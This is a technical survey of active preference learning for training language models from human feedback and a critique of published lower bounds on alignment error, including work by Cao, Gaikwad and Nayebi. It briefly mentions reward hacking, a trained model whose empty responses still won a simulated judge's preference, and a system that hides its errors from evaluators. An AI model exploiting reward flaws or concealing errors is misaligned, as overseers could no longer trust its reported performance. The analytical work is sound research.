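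The tenfold saving comes from several changes combined. In offline training, the original model writes all the responses before the judge compares any. In the new method, the model improves after every 64 choices, so later comparisons involve better responses. An adjustment to the training signal also prevents performance from collapsing. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compares the pair on which 100 versions of the reward model disagree most.

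Asghari and colleagues also tested a version with continual updates that compares two of the 16 responses at random. Comparing this version with the full method gives the closest measure of the value of choosing the pair. They conclude that continual updates and the choice of pairs each contributed large gains. But this comparison does not isolate adaptation either, because in both versions earlier answers change the model that writes later responses.

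Some of the benefit of choosing pairs doesn't depend on earlier feedback. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral." The reward model picked out these pairs before receiving any feedback. A fixed rule against comparing responses with the same meaning might provide some of the same benefit.

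Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million choices would match offline training on a billion. The prediction extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 choices they used. Theory does not guarantee that the reduction in choices will grow to 1,000-fold, because the judge's choices are partly random, and adaptive comparisons lose their exponential advantage once the remaining error is about as small as the noise.

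### A fixed rule that nearly matches adaptive selection

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compare fixed and adaptive ways of choosing which pairs of responses to judge. Thirty language models answered each of about 60,000 prompts, and a large language model judged the selected pairs. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model and, separately, to train Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained Tulu 3 by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour preferred responses without a separate reward model.

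The table shows the improvement over the untrained models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model's score is an average over four benchmarks.

| How the pairs were chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Fixed rule: a small Qwen model against a large one | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Adaptive: most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Adaptive: two responses likely to be the best (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
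| Adaptive: one likely good and one likely bad response (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Adaptive: largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |

With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, the two best adaptive methods produced better language models than 60,000 random comparisons did. The fixed rule did slightly better still on the full set. It also needed no judge, because it assumes the larger model's response is better. For this purpose, then, most of the gain over random pairs didn't require adaptation. The fixed rule did much worse when Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model or used other training algorithms, whereas DRTS and DeltaUCB did well throughout.

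Two of the adaptive methods did worse than random for both models, and another did worse only for the language model. These results show that an objective with good theoretical support can be the wrong one. DTS tends to compare two strong responses, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that a language model learns little from such a pair. Bisection, which is designed to locate an intention, selects near ties because their answers are hardest to predict, but training data may need pairs with clear differences.

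### A closer test with human labels

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, used existing human comparisons from Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless responses. Their learner fitted a weighted sum of features from a small Gemma model. Each method selected 50 pairs of responses at a time. Every pair had one recorded human answer, so no method could obtain a more accurate answer to the same question.

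One of the controls was D-optimal design, which chooses questions to shrink the overall uncertainty about the weights. It did well at first but later improved more slowly. Always asking about the pair closest to a predicted tie did badly at first but caught up later. Zhao and Jun's method combines the two criteria and was the most accurate.

They say that D-optimal design slows down because it ignores the answers. This makes their experiment the closest of these to a test of adaptation. However, their formula for D-optimal design includes the current estimate of the weights, which depends on the answers, so the control may not have been completely fixed.

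### Null and negative results

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. The researchers trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples for each task and several simulated judges. Their active method selected prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then pairs of responses with a large difference in estimated quality. The control picked pairs at random from the current model's responses.

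With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. Active selection also made each round of training take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from a capable model are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. They tested only one active method, so others might do better.

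Active selection did help in some unstable cases. When a safety-trained reward model judged a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, random selection lowered the Gemma model's accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 percentage points on average, with large differences between runs. Active selection caused no such loss. In a training run with the same model and judge, all 16 sampled responses were empty by the end, yet the judge still preferred the trained model more than 70% of the time. Improvement measured by a simulated judge may therefore not make responses better for people.

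Results were also mixed in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), where the active version of the algorithm did much worse than the random one on two of 12 simulated control tasks. Labels from crowd workers were also harder to learn from than simulated ones, possibly because the workers wanted different things. *ActiveDPO* (2025) notes that different active methods will probably perform similarly on very noisy data.

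### Average gains and worst-case floors

Choosing which judgements to collect can greatly reduce the average number needed without reducing the worst-case number. Zhao and Jun's theory provides an example. Suppose a learner must find out whether a person likes or dislikes each of ten features, and each question concerns one feature. Weaker preferences produce noisier answers, so a preference of strength $w$ takes about $1/w^2$ questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

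If nine preferences have strength 1 and one has strength 0.1, a learner that divides its questions equally needs about $10 \times 100 = 1{,}000$ questions. An adaptive learner stops asking about the nine clear preferences early and needs only about $9 + 100 = 109$. But if all ten have strength 0.1, both need about 1,000. So among people whose preferences all have a strength of at least 0.1, adaptation can save most of the questions for many, but it doesn't reduce the number needed in the worst case.

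An experiment with a low average error cannot refute an error floor, because the intention that causes the largest error may not have been tested. Asghari and colleagues used a single simulated judge, which amounts to testing one intention. A high error doesn't confirm a floor either, since a better algorithm might have done well with the same answers.

Adaptive methods can also fail badly in particular cases. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse an algorithm called VPO with three possible responses, one worth 1 and two worth 0. VPO may keep comparing the two bad responses with each other because its estimates of how each compares with the good one are uncertain, but these comparisons never resolve that uncertainty. For some ordinary parameter values, VPO has at least a 16% chance of losing 0.5 or more in every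 round after the first for over 200 million rounds.

The guaranteed utility of 0.60 in the Mechanical Turk trial is also an average over the answers participants actually gave. Each question allowed three answers, because participants could also say they were indifferent, so the guarantee before anyone answers is the lowest value over all $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences of ten answers. Johnston and colleagues had already computed the method's next question for every possible sequence of up to nine answers, so this guarantee could be calculated without more participants.

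## How to check a published claim of unavoidable error

Papers on AI alignment often conclude that some error or cost is unavoidable. For example, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that building or certifying an aligned system for open-ended use is generally infeasible, although narrow problems may be solvable. Part of that argument is that a system's behaviour is hard to verify, which is a different problem from having too little feedback to learn the intended behaviour. Other papers prove explicit lower bounds, which a reader can check with six questions.

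1. Which intentions are allowed? The floor for ten ratings was 0.05 under one slope limit and 0.15 when the score could change three times as fast.
2. What can one answer contain? Ten yes-or-no answers left an error of at least 0.091 in a problem where ten exact ratings achieved 0.05.
3. Does the target stay the same between answers? If every answer is about a new target, earlier answers may not help with the current one.
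4. Who chooses the questions? Nine fixed ratings left an error of at least 0.05 in the search for the right setting, and nine adaptive ones reduced it to 0.001.
5. Does the bound tend to zero as answers accumulate? If it does, it limits how fast a learner can improve but does not prove a permanent error.
6. Does a known algorithm come close to the bound? If none does, the true minimum could be much higher than the bound.

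The answers are often in the definitions and proofs, and they can change what the headline result means.

### A limit that more data cannot lower

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats a person as a two-stage communication channel, in which the person first forms a judgement about what they want and then expresses it in an answer. Each stage can pass on only a limited amount of information, so the answer can contain no more information about the target than the more limited stage allows. This limit is the capacity, $C$.

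The proof uses $M$ equally likely targets, each with its own right action. The right action has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, and any action that doesn't match the target has a loss of at least $\varepsilon + \Delta$. The average loss is therefore at least $\varepsilon + \Delta$ times the chance of picking the wrong target. Fano's inequality limits that chance from below, which gives

$$\text{average loss} \;\ge\; (\varepsilon + \Delta)\left(1 - \frac{C + \ln 2}{\ln M}\right).$$

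With 1,024 targets and a capacity of 3 bits, the second factor is $1 - (3+1)/10 = 0.6$. If a wrong action has a loss of 1 and the right one has a loss of 0, the learner's average loss is at least 0.6.

The first factor, $\Delta$, can be much smaller. Cao also applies the bound to rankings, where the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible rankings, so with 3 bits the second factor is 0.82. But two rankings may disagree about only one of the 45 pairs, so $\Delta$ is 1/45 and the bound on the loss is 0.018. A more widely separated set of rankings might give a stronger bound.

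The number of answers, $m$, does not appear in the formula. Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot reduce a learner's error below the bound if the capacity and the set of targets stay the same. This is true in the model because the learner gets only one answer about each target before it acts. Where Cao analyses a data set of $m$ answers, each answer is about a newly drawn target, so earlier answers contain no information about the current one.

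The conclusion changes if the target stays the same. Suppose the learner receives $m$ answers about it that are independent given the target. Together they can contain up to $3m$ bits, so the second factor becomes $1 - (3m+1)/10$. This is 0.6 for one answer, 0.3 for two and zero for three.

The error can also fall in practice as the learner gets more answers. Identifying one of 1,024 targets takes 10 bits. Suppose each answer has a 30% chance of identifying the target completely and otherwise reveals nothing, so it carries 3 bits on average. After one answer, the learner picks the wrong target about 70% of the time, which is consistent with Cao's bound. After ten independent answers, it picks the wrong target less than 3% of the time.

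Cao assumes that both stages operate independently for each sample, so the theorem does not establish a limit that holds however many answers the learner collects. The limit of 0.6 would hold in that way if the person had formed a single judgement containing only 3 bits about the target and based every answer on it. The theorem applies most naturally to an assistant that meets a new user every time, gets one reply and has to act.

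Cao pairs the lower bound with an upper bound from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a learned model can do on new data than on its training data. The capacity $C$ also limits one term of the upper bound, but substituting that limit adds at least $\sqrt{C/2}$ to the guaranteed loss, however large the data set. For 3 bits, or 2.08 nats, this is about 1.02. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the resulting bound guarantees nothing, and the analysis does not show that any algorithm comes close to 0.6.

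### A bound that shrinks with every answer

Gaikwad's *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, which uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, concerns feedback that is unreliable in a small share of cases. Suppose two possible reward functions agree on 99% of an assistant's tasks and have opposite best actions on the other 1%. On that 1%, people choose the first of two options with probability 0.6 under one reward function and 0.4 under the other. On the other 99%, their answers have the same distribution under both.

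Let $\alpha$ be the share of difficult tasks, $\varepsilon$ the distance of the answer probabilities from one half, and $\gamma$ the value lost by acting on the wrong reward function. Any learner's worst-case expected loss after $n$ tasks is then at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 2\varepsilon \ln\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so $\kappa$ is about 0.081, the same divergence per answer as in the earlier example with opposite goals. The bound falls from about $0.11\gamma$ at $n = 1{,}000$ to below $0.0001\gamma$ at $n = 10{,}000$. It tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the theorem does not show a permanent gap between what people want and what the system learns.

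Gaikwad writes in the abstract that learners need exponentially many samples, but the theorem shows that the lower bound on the loss falls exponentially as samples accumulate. Under this bound, a loss of $0.01\gamma$ requires only about 4,000 tasks, and each further tenfold reduction in loss requires about 2,800 more.

In Gaikwad's proof, a larger $\varepsilon$ makes the two reward functions easier to tell apart, although the paper calls $\varepsilon$ the strength of the bias, which suggests that a larger value makes learning harder. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the bound at 1,000 tasks from $0.11\gamma$ to $0.008\gamma$. The bound stays constant as the number of tasks grows only at $\varepsilon = 0$, when people's answers are the same under both reward functions. The two functions are then an indistinguishable pair, as with the shared bias that left a permanent error however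 many sources the learner consulted.

In this model, tasks arrive at random, and the learner only decides whether to ask about each one. On average, it can therefore ask about at most $n\alpha$ difficult tasks, or ten for every thousand tasks that arrive. If the learner could write its own difficult examples, the bound would not include the factor $\alpha$, and 100 answers would lower that bound as much as 10,000 random tasks do here.

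Gaikwad proposes a *calibration oracle*, which tells the learner which tasks are difficult. With its help, the expected number of queries needed to reduce the loss to $\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{\gamma}{\eta}.$$

For $\eta = 0.01\gamma$, this is about 23,000. The proof's count includes every task that arrives while the learner waits for difficult ones, but the learner needs answers to only about 230 of them.

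The lower bound also counts tasks that arrive, and it applies to learners with the oracle too, so the number of tasks required for a loss of $0.01\gamma$ is between about 4,000 and 23,000. If a learner without the oracle knows where the two reward functions differ, it could ask about all 23,000 tasks and ignore the irrelevant answers. With the oracle, it would need about 99% fewer answers but would have to wait for just as many tasks.

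A team may not know where its feedback is unreliable. A lower bound for that problem would have to include many possible locations, as in the example where the safe action could differ between 10,000 sections of software updates. Gaikwad's lower bound uses only two reward functions with one known region of disagreement, so it does not measure how hard it is to find that region.

### Agreement among many agents

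Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree. The model has $N$ agents and $M$ objectives, such as helpfulness and privacy. Each agent has private information and its own initial beliefs. The agents exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability above $1 - \delta$. Because the model assumes perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, Nayebi argues that the task could only be harder for real agents.

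The main theorem states that, for some objectives and beliefs, the number of bits exchanged must grow at least in proportion to

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. A longer version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), contains the proof. In a simplified form of the proof, each agent privately holds a random number between 0 and 1 for each objective, and the objective's score is half the sum of those numbers. Two agents on their own need about $\log_2((1-\delta)/2\varepsilon)$ bits to agree on the sum. The proof then sums this requirement over all pairs of agents, which produces the factor $N^2$.

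Adding up the bits for every pair counts the same information many times. With 100 agents, one objective, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, there are 4,950 pairs that need about 5.6 bits each, or about 27,600 bits in total. But 99 agents can each use 6 bits to tell the hundredth which of 64 equal parts of the range contains their number. The hundredth agent then adds up all the part numbers, including its own, and sends the total to each of the others in 13 bits. After these $99 \times 19 = 1{,}881$ bits, any two agents' expected scores differ by less than 0.008.

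With 1,000 agents, the sum over pairs grows about 100-fold, to 2.8 million bits, while the second method needs about 22,000. The number of bits the second method needs grows roughly as $N \log N$, so this construction does not support a bound proportional to $N^2$. The framework also requires scores between 0 and 1. Dividing the score by $N/2$ meets this requirement, but then 100 agents agree to within 0.01 before sending any messages, because each agent's own number has little effect on the result.

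The number of objectives, $M$, is a more convincing reason why learning might require a lot of feedback. If the objectives are unrelated, information about one is useless for the others, so the total feedback needed grows in proportion to $M$. In the unscaled example, 1,000 objectives would require 6,000 bits from each person, or 6,000 yes-or-no answers, which is a lot of work but not intractable. The amount of feedback grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own objective.

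Even if the theorem held as stated, it would not set a lower bound on error. The number of bits required grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the permitted disagreement adds about one bit per pair. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since evaluators who all see the same incomplete log could agree perfectly and still be wrong about a system that hides its errors.

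Nayebi gives an algorithm that reaches agreement after a number of messages of order

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of possible states. For two agents and one objective with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the general lower bound is about two bits, while the corresponding upper bound includes a term of order 10,000. Nayebi also proves lower bounds that grow with $D$, but these cover only a narrower class of methods, in which each bit changes the likelihoods of the possible states by a limited factor. Nayebi describes the bounds for this class as closely matching, apart from the second term. With 100 agents, $N^7$ alone is $10^{14}$.

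For two agents with limited computing power, another calculation gives a number of steps far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound on what one method might need, so it does not show that every method needs that many.

A separate result supports Nayebi's claim that *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits flaws in its learned reward, is inevitable in large state spaces. If two agents' beliefs differ only about an event with probability $\nu$, a method that relies on random samples needs about $1/\nu$ samples to detect the difference. Nayebi sets $\nu$ to about $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the number of states, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with $D$. With only 20 states, the event has a probability of about one in 485 million. The exponential growth therefore comes from making the event extremely rare, and a learner that could query the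 event directly would not need so many samples.

Nayebi similarly suggests that developers could get around these barriers by agreeing on a small set of objectives, delegating some decisions or revealing objectives gradually. They could also concentrate their tests on the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering all situations equally. In related work, Nayebi proposes a small set of objectives for *corrigibility*, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown by people.

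### Whether worst-case bounds are too pessimistic

A lower bound can be correct and still be of little use for predicting a system's error with its actual users. Cao's bound assumes that all 1,024 targets are equally likely. If half of all users want the same target, a learner that always picks it is wrong only half the time, even without any feedback.

Mathematicians disputed the same objection long before anyone applied these methods to human feedback. Hirsch and Palais (1992), in *Editors’ remarks*, introduced a critique of information-based complexity by B. N. Parlett and a reply by Traub and Woźniakowski in the same issue of the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. In *Some basic information on information-based complexity theory*, Parlett argued that every surprising worst-case result he knew of depended on an unnatural model. But he thought the theory permitted realistic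 models and that a few illuminating results about them could restore faith in it. He also considered average-case analysis a promising, barely explored area.

In the search among 1,000 goals, the worst case and the average can differ greatly. If each question can test only one goal, finding the right one takes up to 999 questions. But if half of all people hold the first goal, a quarter the second, an eighth the third, and so on, a learner that asks about the goals in that order needs only about two questions on average.

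In their reply, *Perspectives on information-based complexity*, Traub and Woźniakowski define both measures of error. If $e(f)$ is a method's error when the truth is $f$, they are

$$e_{\text{worst}} = \sup_{f \in F} e(f) \qquad\text{and}\qquad e_{\text{average}} = \left(\int_F e(f)^2\, \mu(df)\right)^{1/2}.$$

Average-case error requires a probability distribution $\mu$ over the possible intentions. If a method has an error of 0.01 for 99% of people and 0.5 for the rest, its worst-case error is 0.5 and its average-case error is about 0.015. If the second group is 10% of the population instead, the average-case error rises to about 0.059 and the worst-case error is still 0.5.

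Kadane and Wasilkowski (1983), in *Average Case ε-Complexity in Computer Science*, connected average-case analysis with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior* (a probability for each possibility) and updates it after each answer. According to *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (2019), they later showed that the methods with the smallest average error are exactly the non-random Bayesian decision rules whose prior is $\mu$, the distribution used to compute that average. A team that minimises average error is therefore making a Bayesian decision, and its guarantee depends on how well $\mu$ describes the people it will serve.

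Choosing the prior $\mu$ can be as difficult as choosing the class of possible intentions. A prior based on past users may give almost no weight to a rare but serious objection. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (2017) describes two responses to this kind of problem in numerical analysis. Jerome Sacks and Donald Ylvisaker studied a class of distributions instead of just one, and Houman Owhadi used game theory to select a prior.

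Minimising average error may also be the wrong aim when choosing questions. *Optimality Criteria for Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (2019) points out that the measurements that minimise average error are not necessarily the best for a method that must also report its uncertainty. An assistant that decides when to ask for help needs a reliable measure of uncertainty as well as a good estimate.

Krieg and Ullrich defend worst-case analysis but concede to its critics that an application often involves one unknown function, not a whole class. Since the class represents what we know beforehand, they treat its worst-case error as the best available guarantee. They argue that when the right class is unclear, comparing several can still show which assumptions reduce the amount of data needed and which bottlenecks remain.

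Their defence shows only that a bound follows from its assumptions. Novak warns that a seemingly small change in those assumptions can reverse whether adaptive questions help. A paper's claim is therefore more convincing if the error floor stays about the same for several plausible classes of intentions.

### Combining worst-case and Bayesian guarantees

In some problems, the two approaches lead to the same estimate. Verbii (2026), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Bayesian Learning*, studies functions in a Hilbert space whose size is at most $\varepsilon$, measured with a total error of at most $\eta$. The Bayesian counterpart is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the unknown function as random and assumes a correlation between its values at different points. Let $V_\nu(x)$ be the model's remaining variance at $x$, in units of its prior scale, when it assumes a ratio $\nu$ of noise variance to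 prior variance. The radius of information for the value at $x$ then satisfies

$$\operatorname{rad}(x)^2 = \min_{\nu > 0}\; V_\nu(x)\left(\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{\nu}\right).$$

Suppose the scores of two behaviours have a correlation of 0.8, the size limit is 1, and people rate the first behaviour with an error of at most 0.1. Before the rating, the worst-case error for the second behaviour is 1. The best estimate after the rating, 0.74 times the rating, lowers this error to 0.68. The Bayesian model gives the same estimate when the ratio $\nu$ is about 0.08.

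Verbii credits much of this correspondence to earlier work. The paper also describes a Bayesian interpretation of the Chebyshev centre. Suppose a learner considers every possible prior over the feasible set and minimises its largest expected squared error across them. For a single score, its best estimate is the midpoint of the values the feasible set allows, which is the Chebyshev centre. Worst-case analysis is therefore equivalent to having no information about which prior is right. Verbii leaves open what happens if the learner can rule out some priors but not choose a single one.

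Verbii also tested worst-case methods in three existing Bayesian systems, with mixed results. In a program that solves differential equations from noisy data, a rule based on the known noise level reduced the median error by a factor of 23 to 47 compared with the program's original setting. At each of two noise levels, the worst-case intervals contained the true solution at all 432 test points.

On ordinary prediction tasks, *split-conformal prediction* did better than the worst-case intervals on a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that miss the true value. It sets interval widths using errors on examples held back from training, so it relies on new examples being similar to the old ones. When Verbii changed the distribution of the test data, the worst-case intervals still had the required coverage on every data set, but they scored worse than split-conformal intervals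 in most comparisons.

None of these tests used human feedback. For a team that collects it, the results suggest estimating the error on familiar requests from held-back judgements, and using a worst-case bound for behaviours unlike any that people have judged. That bound is only as reliable as the assumption connecting the new behaviours to the old ones.
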